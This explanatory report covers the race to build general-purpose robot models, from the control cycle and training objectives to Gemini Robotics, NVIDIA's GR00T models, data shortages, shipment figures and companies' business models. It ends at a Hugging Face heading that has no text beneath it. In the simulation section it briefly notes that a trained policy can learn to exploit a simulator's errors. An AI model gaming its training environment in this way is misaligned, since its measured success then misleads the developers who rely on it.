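# Competition in general-purpose robotics and the pace of robot deployment

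## What a general-purpose robot is and how a model controls it

A general-purpose robot is a robot meant to do many different tasks in places that haven't been set up for it. Engineers built or programmed almost all the robots at work today for a single task, such as welding one seam on one car door. Many companies hope to change this with large AI models, betting that a model trained on enough examples could control any robot for any task. These companies include Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), NVIDIA (a chip maker), Hugging Face (which runs a popular website for sharing AI models), and many start-ups and Chinese robot makers. They compete hard, which may affect when they release their models and how carefully they test them.

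### One control cycle

For example, a two-armed robot might work at a bench in a car-parts plant, with a bin of loose metal brackets on its left and a slotted rack on its right. A worker has typed the instruction "put the brackets in the rack". One camera points down at the bench, and each wrist has another. The numbers below are illustrative but realistic in size.

The three cameras each take a picture at the same moment. Software shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into 256 small squares, and a neural network turns every square into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction and the current angles of the arms' joints, which sensors measure, also become lists of numbers. The model takes all of these lists as input and, about a tenth of a second later, outputs target positions for fourteen joints and two grippers at fifty moments spread over the next second. These 800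 numbers are all positions, and none of them refers to a bracket.

A much simpler program then takes over. It runs on a controller inside the robot, perhaps a thousand times a second, and for each joint it sets the motor's turning force, or torque, by a rule of this kind:

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) − D × (joint speed)

K sets how hard the joint pulls towards its target, and D damps the motion so that the arm does not overshoot. Suppose the elbow is at 40 degrees, its target is 41, and it is already turning towards the target at 10 degrees a second. If K is 5 newton-metres per degree and D is 0.1 newton-metres per degree per second, the rule gives a torque of (5 × 1) − (0.1 × 10) = 4 newton-metres. The motor's electronics convert that into a current, the elbow turns, the sensor measures the new angle, and the rule runs again.

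After about half a second, the robot discards the remaining targets, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats. If a bracket slips out of the gripper just after the cameras take a picture, the arm keeps moving the empty gripper towards the rack. At half a metre a second, it travels 25 centimetres before a new picture can change its course. Developers can shorten the gap between pictures with a faster chip, which costs more and uses more power, or with a smaller model, which usually handles fewer situations.

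The next picture shows an empty gripper. A well-trained model outputs a movement back to the bin. A badly trained one may keep repeating the placing motion without a bracket until a worker stops it. This counts as an intervention, which is any occasion when a person has to correct, restart or take over a robot. The other basic measure is the success rate, the share of attempts at a defined task that meet a stated criterion, such as a bracket sitting in the right slot.

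A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. A VLA can work alone, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* pairs one with an embodied reasoning model, which interprets the scene, plans the steps and checks progress while the VLA controls the movements. Given the instruction "get this bench ready for the next shift", the reasoning model would list the jobs and the VLA would move the brackets. Some other developers build a world action model, which predicts future video and the robot's movements together.

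### Near relatives, and the question of legs

The welding arm in a car plant has a body general enough to spray paint or stack boxes. But an engineer has programmed the positions it moves through, and the factory has built a cell around it where clamps hold each door in the same spot. If a door is two centimetres out of place, the weld will be in the wrong place too, unless someone has added a camera or another sensor to correct for it. An industrial arm is therefore limited mostly by its program and surroundings, and a general-purpose robot has to work without pre-programmed positions or a cell built around its task.

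A robot vacuum cleaner works well enough in rooms that nobody arranged for it, even among chair legs and stray socks, but it has only one task and a body that can do little else.

The driverless car is harder to exclude from the definition, because it relies on large trained models, works in streets full of strangers, and has a longer record with the public than any robot with hands. But it does only one task, and its outputs are limited to steering, braking and accelerating. Its physical problem is also different, since it has to avoid contact, while the robot at the bench has to touch objects that slip, bend and jam, and apply the right force to them.

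Generality is a matter of degree. A robot that can do thirty jobs in any kitchen is more general than one that can do four jobs in one kitchen. Because the definition depends on what the makers intend, a company can call its robot general-purpose long before the robot can do much.

Being humanoid is a different property from being general-purpose, though people often confuse the two. *加速する中国のヒューマノイドロボット戦略* (金, 2026), an essay on China's humanoid strategy, defines a humanoid as a robot with a human-like appearance, normally two arms with hands, two legs, a torso and a head, that can work in places designed for people without changes to those places. The essay adds that in practice the word also covers robots with wheels instead of legs. This definition combines a shape with an ability, but a robot can easily have one without the other. For example, a robot that performs one fixed dance at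 trade fairs may have a human shape but no generality, while a pair of arms on a bench that both folds shirts and packs boxes is more general despite having no legs.

There is a decent case for giving robots a human shape, since stairs, door handles and tools suit human bodies, and a robot with human proportions can learn more directly from recordings of people. But legs use energy even when the robot stands still, and a two-legged robot can fall on someone. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, expect much of the near-term AI that acts through machines to take less human forms. Model makers are hedging, with Google DeepMind advertising the same VLA for two-armed robots and full humanoids.

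### From a program to a trained model

A robot foundation model is a large model trained on broad data so that it can control several kinds of robot and be adapted to new tasks. The VLA at the bracket bench would usually be one.

A conventional program for the same bench is a list of instructions, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper, and stopping if the sensor detects nothing. An engineer can read the list and find the line that caused a fault. When the plant switches to a new bracket, someone may have to rewrite the program. A foundation model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set by training rather than written by an engineer. To change the job, the worker types a different instruction. If the robot then does badly, the developer collects some examples of the new job and trains the model a little further. Google DeepMind says adapting its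 model to a new two-armed robot takes a few hours.

This flexibility makes failures harder to predict and diagnose. A faulty program tends to make the same mistake in the same conditions until an engineer corrects it, but a trained model may place two hundred brackets and fumble the next because the light changed. Nobody can trace that failure to a particular number in the model.

Most training for this kind of work is imitation. A demonstration is one recorded example of a task, done by a person or by a robot under a person's control. At every recorded moment there is a set of pictures and an action that followed, and training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

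error = sum over all recorded moments of (model's action − demonstrated action)²

When a model learns by imitation, a small error puts the arm in a position slightly different from any in the demonstrations. The model has less relevant training data for that position, so its next error tends to be bigger. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, which is one reason long tasks are so much harder than short ones. Developers deliberately collect recordings of robots recovering from bad positions because training on them helps a great deal.

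### Where the data come from

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot at a distance, produces the data closest to what a model needs, because a computer records the robot's own camera images, joint angles and commands. The operator may move a pair of lightweight copies of the robot's arms, or wear a headset and hold controllers. Collecting data this way is slow, since each hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour with a working robot. Developers also use teleoperation to rescue stuck robots, and recordings of these rescues provide the examples of recovery that imitation otherwise lacks.

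Handheld grippers let people record demonstrations without a robot. A person uses a gripper like the robot's, with a camera attached, to load a dishwasher or sort brackets, and software works out the gripper's path from the video. One person can do this in twenty different kitchens in a week, which would be much harder if they had to bring a robot. But the recording contains no information about the robot's arm, so a real robot may be unable to reach some of the paths or follow them fast enough.

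Video of people is by far the most plentiful source of training data, but it also lacks the most information. A clip of someone tightening a bolt contains no joint angles, motor commands or measure of how hard the hand pressed. Developers have to estimate the hand's motion and translate it to a two-fingered gripper, or use the video only to teach a model how objects usually move.

In simulation, the robot, the bench and the brackets are all software. Thousands of copies can run at once, faster than real time, and dropping a bracket does no damage. Developers randomly vary the friction, the lighting and the weights of objects so that the model does not depend on one set of simulated conditions. Training in simulation has worked well for walking but works less well for hands, because simulators only approximate friction, cloth, cables and small contacts, and a policy can learn to exploit a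 simulator's errors.

Even with four sources, robot data are scarce compared with text. AI companies could train on text that people had put on the internet over decades for other reasons, but there was no similar stock of recorded joint angles. Ten trillion words, an ordinary amount for training a large language model, would take about 1.1 billion hours to read aloud at 150 words a minute. A company with a thousand teleoperators, each recording for 2,000 hours a year, would need around 550 years to collect as many hours of demonstrations. The comparison is crude because an hour of video carries far more raw information than an hour of speech, though much of that information is repetitive, such as the same bench seen from the same angle. Robot data are also harder to reuse than text, which any language model can train on, because commands for an arm with seven joints do not fit an arm with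 six.

Developers partly make up for the shortage of robot data by starting with a model already trained on text and images from the web. Such a model can identify a bracket in a picture before it has trained on any robot data, so it has less to learn from the demonstrations.

### The parts that companies compete over

The bracket robot needs a model, a body, chips to run the model, data, and probably a simulator. A different company may supply each one. Rachman and colleagues note that some firms concentrate on the brain and others on the body, while only a few attempt both.

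Hardware still holds the field back. Rachman and colleagues list mechanical hands among the lasting limitations because they are far less dexterous than human hands. A robot's chips limit the size of the model it can run onboard. The robot can instead send pictures to a data centre, but a network connection adds delay and sometimes fails, so Google DeepMind offers a lighter version of its VLA that runs on the robot. Developers tend to stay with the company that makes their simulator, because moving a robot, its tasks and its training code to another simulator is tedious.

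Yano Research Institute's *フィジカルAI世界市場に関する調査を実施（2026年）* (2026), a Japanese market-research release, argues that competition is shifting from the performance of individual hardware to skill at integrating sensing, AI computation, control and drive into one system. This is plausible given how the control cycle works, since even an excellent model produces targets too late if it runs on a slow chip, and good targets don't help if the gripper cannot hold a bracket.

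Data may matter most for the pace of competition. Yano Research Institute also expects the ability to collect and use data from robots in operation to become important. Deployment means regular use of a robot for its owner's purposes, outside a trial run by the developer. If Yano is right, deployment gives the developer revenue and, if the customer agrees to share it, training data from the robot's failures and from people's interventions to resolve them. A company would then have a reason to deploy robots early even if it loses money on each one.

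### How many robots there are

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026. Most of the robots in use are single-purpose.

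Humanoids are a tiny group by comparison, and counts of them vary considerably. Rachman and colleagues write that about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and that around 82,000 are projected for 2026. They link the projection to a release by Yano Research Institute but give no separate source for the 2024 estimate, which is reasonably close to other figures. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts 2024 production at fewer than 2,000. The research firm IDC, as reported in Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*, puts the rise in shipments in 2025 at about 508%, which implies roughly 3,000 the year before.

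The forecast of 82,000 looks too high. Counterpoint Research, another market-research firm, counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship about 44,000 more in the last three months, nearly three times as many as in the third quarter. Other forecasts vary widely. Bank of America's researchers expect 90,000 for the year, according to Yicai's *2025年全球售出约7000台人形机器人* (2026). Smart Analytics Global forecasts nearly 60,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Berg Insight forecasts 16,000, according to a report by I-Connect007, but Counterpoint's count had already passed that by the middle of the year.

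The firms' figures differ partly because they count different things. *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) gives the International Federation of Robotics' count of humanoids sold in 2025. Yicai explains that the count is this low because it covers industrial and professional service use and leaves out consumer, military and medical robots. Yano Research Institute expects shipments of about 100,000 robots with "physical AI" in 2026, across seven categories that include industrial arms, drones and humanoids. If its forecast of 82,000 humanoids is also right, then either humanoids make up about four-fifths of that total or many of them ship without the kind of AI that could make them general-purpose.

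Shipment figures also overstate deployment. The federation found that institutions and companies bought most of the 7,000 humanoids it counted to help develop AI models, according to CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026). Many of these robots are therefore meant to relieve the data shortage. Interact Analysis found that production rose tenfold in 2025, while real-world use rose by only 10%. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* reports that entertainment, performance, data production and research accounted for more than 60% of some 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehousing and logistics for 5%. Factories and warehouses therefore took about 4,000 humanoids in six months, while factories expect to install 655,000 industrial robots over the full year.

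## Four competing designs for robot control

Developers disagree about what kind of model should control a general-purpose robot. Many rely on a vision-language-action model (VLA) alone. Google DeepMind uses an embodied reasoning model to direct a VLA, and NVIDIA switched to a world action model in November 2026. General models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, sold mainly for writing, coding and office work, have begun to score well on robot tests. If they keep improving, start-ups that have spent their money on specialised robot models may have little to sell.

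### A VLA alone

The robot at the bracket bench runs on a VLA alone, which turns images, an instruction and joint angles straight into target positions. A VLA usually has two parts. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), one module interprets the images and the instruction, and the other uses the first module's output to turn random numbers into movements. NVIDIA's *Gr00t-N1.5* (2025) describes a successor with the same structure.

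The random numbers solve a problem with plain squared error. Suppose a lamp stands between the bin and the rack, and half the demonstrators carry the bracket round its left side and half round its right. The movement with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which goes straight into the lamp. Many developers therefore train the model to clean up noise instead. They take a block of demonstrated movements *a* and a block of random numbers *n* of the same size, and mix them in a proportion *s* between 0 and 1:

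x = s × a + (1 − s) × n

VLA loss = average of ‖ f(x, s, images, instruction, joint angles) − (a − n) ‖²

Here f is the model, and the squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences over every number in the block. The model has to output a − n, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement. For a single joint, suppose the demonstrated target is 41 degrees, the random number is 1 and s is one half. Then x is 21 and the correct direction is 40. If the model outputs 37, the error is 3² = 9. To generate a movement, the model starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the direction it outputs. Different noise can lead to different movements, so the arm may go round the lamp on either side.

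A VLA learns mostly from demonstrations, and it may not need many to learn a simple new task. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, could learn a new short task from as few as 100 demonstrations. With further training, it folded an origami fox.

The main weakness of this design is that it handles long tasks poorly. A VLA trained on short demonstrations outputs the next second of movement, and the loss above does not reward it for checking whether the last step worked. Google DeepMind (2025) partly addressed this in Gemini Robotics 1.5, whose VLA can itself divide a long task into shorter segments before it moves. The design also depends on recordings that include a robot's own actions, which are the scarcest kind of data.

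### What Gemini Robotics has done in the laboratory

Google DeepMind has given unusually detailed results for one VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that controls a humanoid's legs as well as its arms. Earlier versions controlled only the upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces the company's success rates for eleven tasks. The same parameters controlled all the robots.

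| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, whole body | Pick up from shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with five-fingered hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two arms with two-fingered grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
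| | Sort varied tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The five-fingered results average 49% across five tasks, but the robot unscrewed the bulb 92% of the time and screwed it in only 36% of the time. Utomo attributes the difference to the motion, because unscrewing tolerates error, whereas screwing in requires keeping the bulb aligned while applying torque. All five percentages are multiples of four, which would fit 25 attempts per task. If there were 25, chance could easily explain the differences among the four weaker tasks, but not the gap between them and unscrewing.

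The table can't support Utomo's other conclusion, that more fingers gave worse results on fine work, because the grippers and hands did different tasks. Only the hands had to tie a rubbish bag, for example. Developers use hands for jobs that are awkward with two fingers, so the hands were probably doing harder work. The same objection applies to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which describes a widening gap between grippers and hands.

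Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed three and a half months later, on 10 November 2026. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the laboratory results. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster.

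These gains are relative, so they don't give the absolute success rates. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any group of tasks whose rate doubled must have started at 50% or lower, and any group that gained 30% at 77% or lower. If the dustpan task were among those that doubled, it would now succeed 64% of the time. With the speed gain, a task that took one minute now takes 46 to 50 seconds.

Google DeepMind advertises the new model as having "human-level dexterity" with hands that have 22 separately moving joints. In July, Parada had said the company was still working towards that level. The gains are large for three and a half months, but they don't establish the claim. Establishing it would require absolute success rates and completion times for robots and people on the same tasks.

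### A reasoning model that directs a VLA

Gemini Robotics ER 2 (ER stands for embodied reasoning) takes video, sound and text as input. It outputs words and sends commands to other software, but it does not output joint positions. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer gives the model a list of tools it may use, such as a VLA or a navigation program, and streams the robot's video to it.

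To get the bracket bench ready for the next shift, the reasoning model might send the VLA the instruction "put the brackets in the rack". While the arms move, the reasoning model keeps processing video and estimates how much of the job is done. When the rack is full, the model sends the next instruction. If a bracket has fallen on the floor, it can send the VLA an instruction to pick it up or send the worker a request for help.

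This supervision can be worth a lot on long jobs. Suppose a VLA succeeds at each step 90% of the time and a job has five steps. Without supervision, the whole job succeeds 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. If the reasoning model detects every failure and orders one retry, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the job 95%. If it detects only four failures in five, the job still succeeds 87% of the time. (All this assumes that a failed step leaves things in a state where the robot can try again, which is true of a dropped bracket and false of a dropped egg.)

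NVIDIA has measured a gain of this kind with its own action model, GR00T 2. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易玉琴, 2026), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports a test in which a robot tried to assemble three kinds of toy 100 times each. GR00T 2 alone succeeded 71 to 84 times. The robot succeeded 97 or 98 times when a reasoning model checked the work and called other tools if something went wrong.

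This design is weakest at checking the robot's work. Hansen and Xu had ER 2 sort video frames into five levels of progress, and it chose the right level 57.4% of the time. Guessing would get 20%, and the best general model in the comparison got 46.2%, but getting more than two frames in five wrong is still a high error rate for a supervisor. ER 2 is better at finding the moment when something happens, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. With an error of that size, a robot pouring coffee at 50 millilitres a second would pour about 48 millilitres too much or too little.

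Google DeepMind also tested how well ER 2 directs a person or a VLA to control a robot. According to Utomo, ER 2 scored 74% when a person following its instructions controlled the robot remotely, 60% with a VLA on a real robot, and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. Utomo argues that the person makes up for vague instructions and recovers from bad grasps. That seems right, and it explains the 14-point gap between the person and the VLA on a real robot. But even with a person controlling the robot, ER 2 fell 26 points short of a perfect score, so better motor control alone would not fix this design.

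ER 2 is built on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and faster general models, according to Utomo. It therefore needs far fewer robot recordings than a VLA, though the VLA underneath still needs its own recordings. Google DeepMind paired ER 2 with the VLA Gemini Robotics 2.5 in a trial at Mercedes-Benz.

### A world action model

A world action model takes the same inputs as a VLA, but it also predicts the video that the robot's cameras will record next. 易玉琴 gives the example of a robot pushing a part into a slot. The model has to predict how the arm will move and also what will happen when the part touches the slot. GR00T 2 does both with one network, which turns noise into pictures and movements together. In simple form, the training objective of such a model is:

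loss = video error + m × λ × movement error

Both errors measure how badly the model cleans up noise, as in the VLA loss. Developers choose λ to set how much the movements count. The variable m is 1 for a recording that includes movements and 0 for plain video.

The video error lets the model learn from recordings that contain no robot. For example, if a person in a clip fumbles a bracket and the model predicts that the bracket will stay between the fingers, the video error rises, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A VLA could learn from the same clip only after a developer had estimated the person's movements.

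NVIDIA used this freedom on a large scale. It trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people, 10,000 hours of demonstrations with handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation, according to 易玉琴. Human video made up 92% of the hours and robot teleoperation 5%, an amount a dozen teleoperators could record in a year.

In a controlled comparison, NVIDIA trained models on increasing amounts of human video and tested them on 72 tasks with real robots. The progress score rose from 50% to 70%. This score gives credit for partly completed tasks, so the success rate could be much lower. For example, a robot that picks up a bracket but never places it may score half.

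NVIDIA also tested GR00T 2 on 50 tasks that the robot had not done before. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), NVIDIA's own announcement, gives an average success rate of 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five. With no demonstrations, the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, according to Docca, which is a different measure from the average success rate. 易玉琴 gives that rate as 40%.

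In the untrained case, the robot completed 40 of 50 tasks (80%) at least once, but its reported average success rate was 40%. Both figures can be true if it succeeded about half the time on those 40 tasks, since it never completed the other ten. The share of tasks completed at least once also tends to rise with more attempts. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but would be useless in a factory. The average is the better guide to how the robot would do at work, although only 易玉琴's article reports the 40%, and Docca gives no average to check it against.

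易玉琴 reports that five demonstrations amount to less than three minutes of robot data, and that the extra training takes about half an hour on one high-end consumer graphics card. If this holds up outside NVIDIA's laboratory, a plant could teach a robot a new job within an hour. However, a 95% success rate still means one failure in 20 attempts, which in most factory jobs would be several an hour.

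GR00T 2 can also learn tasks from demonstrations that the robot didn't perform itself. One robot succeeded 65% of the time at lining a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wetting the paper, after training on demonstrations of that task only by people. Another assembled a toy truck 60% of the time after training on demonstrations with a handheld gripper. The model still needed general recordings of each robot's own movements to adapt to its joints.

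A world action model has to do more computation than a VLA of similar size, because video contains far more numbers than joint positions do. NVIDIA made a smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, which takes about 124 milliseconds per prediction on the computer inside a Unitree G1 humanoid. Predictions also get worse in unfamiliar scenes. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes an open model trained first on 50,000 hours of human video alone and then on robot data. In a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 92% of the time in tidy scenes and 69% of the time in randomised ones, which are much closer to conditions in a home.

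### A general model at the controls

A general model such as Claude or GPT is trained mainly on text, images and code. To let it control a robot directly, a developer sends it camera images and a description of the robot, and the model outputs one movement at a time, such as a new gripper position.

Alternatively, the model can write a program. For the bracket bench, the program might find a bracket in the camera image, move the gripper above it, lower and close the gripper, and measure the gap between the fingers. If the gap is zero, the gripper is empty and the program tries again. Google DeepMind (2025) used this method with the first Gemini Robotics-ER, which handled everything from perception to code and succeeded two to three times as often as the general model Gemini 2.0. An engineer can read and correct such a program. But its performance is limited by the functions it calls, and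 it is hard to specify in advance what to do when a bracket jams at an odd angle.

General models have improved quickly at robot control. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 tasks for two-armed robots, according to 易玉琴. The previous version, Fable 5.1, scored 27.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8%. Anthropic ran these tests itself and says Fable 5.2 beat most specialised robot models. It also released videos of the model controlling real robots to manipulate a Rubik's cube, unscrew bottle caps and draw pictures, but gave no success rates.

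GPT-6 Astra scored 30% on one simulated benchmark but completed 74.8% of attempts on another, RoboLab-120, where it beat several specialised models. NVIDIA ran the RoboLab-120 study and connected the model to the robot through an agent framework, software that lets a model call tools and act over many steps. The tasks differ and the set-ups may differ too, so neither score is strong evidence of how well GPT-6 Astra controls robots in general.

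It is also unclear whether the general models have overtaken GR00T 2. Docca places GR00T 2 among the top three on both benchmarks, but those rankings cover only VLAs and world action models.

Speed is a bigger problem than accuracy. GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds on average to produce each action, about 150 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo, which took 124 milliseconds. A robot moving at one metre a second would travel about 18.6 metres while waiting for GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 12 centimetres for GR00T 2 Turbo. In practice the robot would stop and wait, so a job with 30 actions would include more than nine minutes of standing still. A simulator can pause everything while the model computes, but in a real workplace other objects, such as a falling bracket, would keep moving.

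Writing a program avoids most of this delay, because the model computes once and the robot then runs the program at full speed. Having the general model direct a faster one is another way to avoid it. Docca describes software that lets AI agents call GR00T 2's skills in sequence and recover from errors, and the reasoning model in the toy-assembly test did a similar job.

The designs are partly complementary. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, began his presentation of GR00T 2 by joking that "winter is coming" for robotics researchers because of models like GPT-6 Astra, but he ended it optimistically. 易玉琴 expects general models to take over more of the understanding and decision-making while specialised models handle movements that need a fast response. This division of work is the most likely outcome for the next few years. It would help companies with a strong general model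 and put pressure on start-ups, because NVIDIA plans to give the specialised part away. OpenAI also seems to favour the general model. In November 2026 it dissolved its robotics research team and moved the researchers into the team that builds its core models.

### Will more data produce dexterity?

All of these designs rest on the hope that enough data will eventually make robots skilled with their hands. In 2025 two well-known roboticists argued that more data would not achieve this, or at least not soon.

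Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum, made the more radical case in his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. A human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, and people rely on them for almost everything they do with their fingers. Videos of people don't record what those receptors sense. Brooks also rejected the comparison with speech and image recognition. In his view, those fields succeeded partly because engineers had already worked out how to capture and prepare the right data, and nobody has done this for touch.

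Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, was concerned with the quantity of data. In *Good Old-Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000-Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text that a large language model trains on. This is about right, since reading it aloud would take 1.1 billion hours, or roughly 127,000 years. Goldberg proposed that engineers use conventional methods, such as geometry and models of physics, to make robots good enough to sell, and then collect data from those robots at work.

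The best evidence for the other side comes from companies that have varied the amount of human video and measured the effect. When NVIDIA increased the video used for an earlier VLA from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, average task completion more than doubled, according to Hugging Face's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7*. Dyna Robotics, an American start-up, went from 1,000 hours to a million with its world action model Dyna-2. gmagazine reports that performance followed a scaling law, a regular curve from which developers can predict the benefit of more data. The curve also held for robot data that the model had not trained on, and the experiments suggested that predicting video made the transfer from human video to robots work.

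These results weaken Goldberg's objection. GR00T 2 learned new tasks from five demonstrations after fewer than 450,000 hours of training data, which suggests that robots may need far less data than language models do. The gap in available data is still almost as wide as Goldberg described. O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, writes that NVIDIA already has a million hours of human video with head and hand movements tracked throughout, but that is less than a thousandth of 1.1 billion hours.

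The cost of further progress could still be a problem. Most paid work requires success rates well above 95%, and gains that depend on multiplying the data get expensive quickly. GR00T 2 trained on about 20 times as much human video as the earlier VLA. Another twentyfold increase would take about eight million hours of video, eight times what NVIDIA has.

Goldberg's proposal has also held up well. In the toy-assembly test, the reasoning model raised the number of successes from between 71 and 84 to 97 or 98 without any new demonstrations. It did this by checking and retrying, which is an old engineering idea. General models that write robot programs may even make conventional engineering cheap, because companies would no longer need engineers to write every program by hand.

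Brooks's objection is harder to answer, because more video of the same kind adds no information about touch. Hand tracking adds only positions, and O’Shei lists touch and joint torques among the things that pictures of hands lack. The light-bulb results fit Brooks's objection, since people usually start a screw thread by feel, but there are other possible explanations, such as the fingers hiding the thread from the cameras.

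But vision has taken robots further than Brooks's argument suggests. Parada describes the VLA in Gemini Robotics 2 as converting vision and language into motor control, and it succeeded at precise insertion with a gripper nine times in ten. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can tie bows, although the relative gains reported for it don't show how reliably.

Simulation may supply some of the missing information, because a simulator has to compute the forces between objects anyway. According to Docca, NVIDIA's latest simulation software can model cables, cloth, hands with many joints and even a strawberry deforming in a robot's grip. The start-up MicroAGI is using the software to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables, which requires clicking the plug into place. But simulated forces are least reliable in the delicate contacts Brooks has in mind.

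More data will probably keep making robots better at grasping, placing and simple assembly. It is still unclear whether it will make them good at tasks that people do by feel. Developers could test this by training the same five-fingered hand on the same demonstrations, with and without readings from fingertip touch sensors, and comparing the results on tasks such as starting a screw thread. If the readings made little difference even with plenty of data, Brooks would be wrong that robots need touch data.

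## What the companies offer and who may use it

The car-parts plant with the bracket bench could not buy Gemini Robotics 2.5, because Google DeepMind limits its VLAs to partners and selected testers. The plant could download one of NVIDIA's earlier GR00T models in an afternoon, but it would still need a robot, a chip and someone who knows how to train the model. It could instead get a humanoid from a company such as Figure, which supplies the robot and the model together.

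These differences follow mostly from how each company earns its money.

| Company | Main source of money | What it gives away in robotics | Who may use its robot models | Whose robots they control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's other businesses | Some research software | VLA: partners and testers. Reasoning model: developers generally | Other companies' |
| NVIDIA | Chips | Models, data, a simulator, a reference humanoid | Anyone, within the licence | Other companies' |
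| Hugging Face | Cloud services | The LeRobot library, hosting, small models | Anyone, within the licence | Mostly cheap arms |
| Physical Intelligence | Investors | Weights of some models | Anyone, for the published models | Other companies' |
| Skild AI | Investors and business customers | Little | Customers | Other companies' |
| Figure, 1X | Investors and robot customers | Little | Customers, as part of the robot | Their own |
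| Tesla | Cars | Little | Tesla itself | Its own |
| Unitree | Robots | Some models and data | Anyone, for the published models | Its own |

### Google DeepMind: a restricted VLA and a widely available planner

Google DeepMind supplies models to companies that build robots. Its closest partner is Apptronik, the Texan maker of the Apollo 2 humanoid. Google joined a funding round for Apptronik in 2025. In January 2026, Google DeepMind announced a similar partnership with Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid. Partners get early access to the VLA and help adapting it, and Google DeepMind gets robots to test on without manufacturing them.

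Its embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is available to developers much more widely. One reason is probably that it is easier to support. ER 2 outputs words and commands to other software, so a developer can use it with a new arm without retraining, whereas a VLA usually needs some training on each new body. Another likely reason is that Google keeps more control over it. ER 2 runs on Google's servers, so Google can change it, withdraw it or block a user at any time.

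The lighter VLA that runs on the robot is harder to control in this way, because its parameters are stored on someone else's computer and the robot can work without a network connection. Google has to rely on contracts and any protection it builds into the software, so it has good reason to choose its testers carefully.

Google can afford to wait because its other businesses pay for the research. But restricting access means Google DeepMind has fewer customers, and so fewer robots at work from which it could collect recordings of failures and rescues.

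### NVIDIA: free models that help sell chips

NVIDIA makes most of its money from chips, which a robot developer may need to train a model in a data centre, test it in simulation on graphics cards, and run it on a small computer inside the robot. A free model makes all three purchases more attractive.

NVIDIA launched Jetson Thor, its computer for robots, in August 2025 and priced the main module at $2,999 each for orders of 1,000. A company that built 1,000 robots around a free GR00T model would have spent about $3 million on these modules alone. The model's parameters could in principle run on a rival's chip, but NVIDIA tunes its software for its own chips, so a developer who switches has to redo some of the tuning.

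NVIDIA also gives away simulation software and offers a reference humanoid, a ready-made combination of body, chips and software that other developers can start from. It developed Newton, an open program for simulating physics, with Disney Research and its main rival, Google DeepMind.

By its own count, NVIDIA has published more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face, more than any other contributor. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, presents this as evidence of a long commitment to open models, but NVIDIA has released only about a tenth of its human motion data. Other developers can adapt a GR00T model with the published data, but they would struggle to train an equally good one from scratch.

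NVIDIA has promised to release the weights of GR00T 2, its new world action model, in December 2026. Their value to the bracket plant depends on the licence. A research-only licence would let a university test the model but not let the plant use it on a production line. Some licences also forbid particular uses or require anyone who shares an altered copy to do so under the same terms.

### Hugging Face: shared software and small robots

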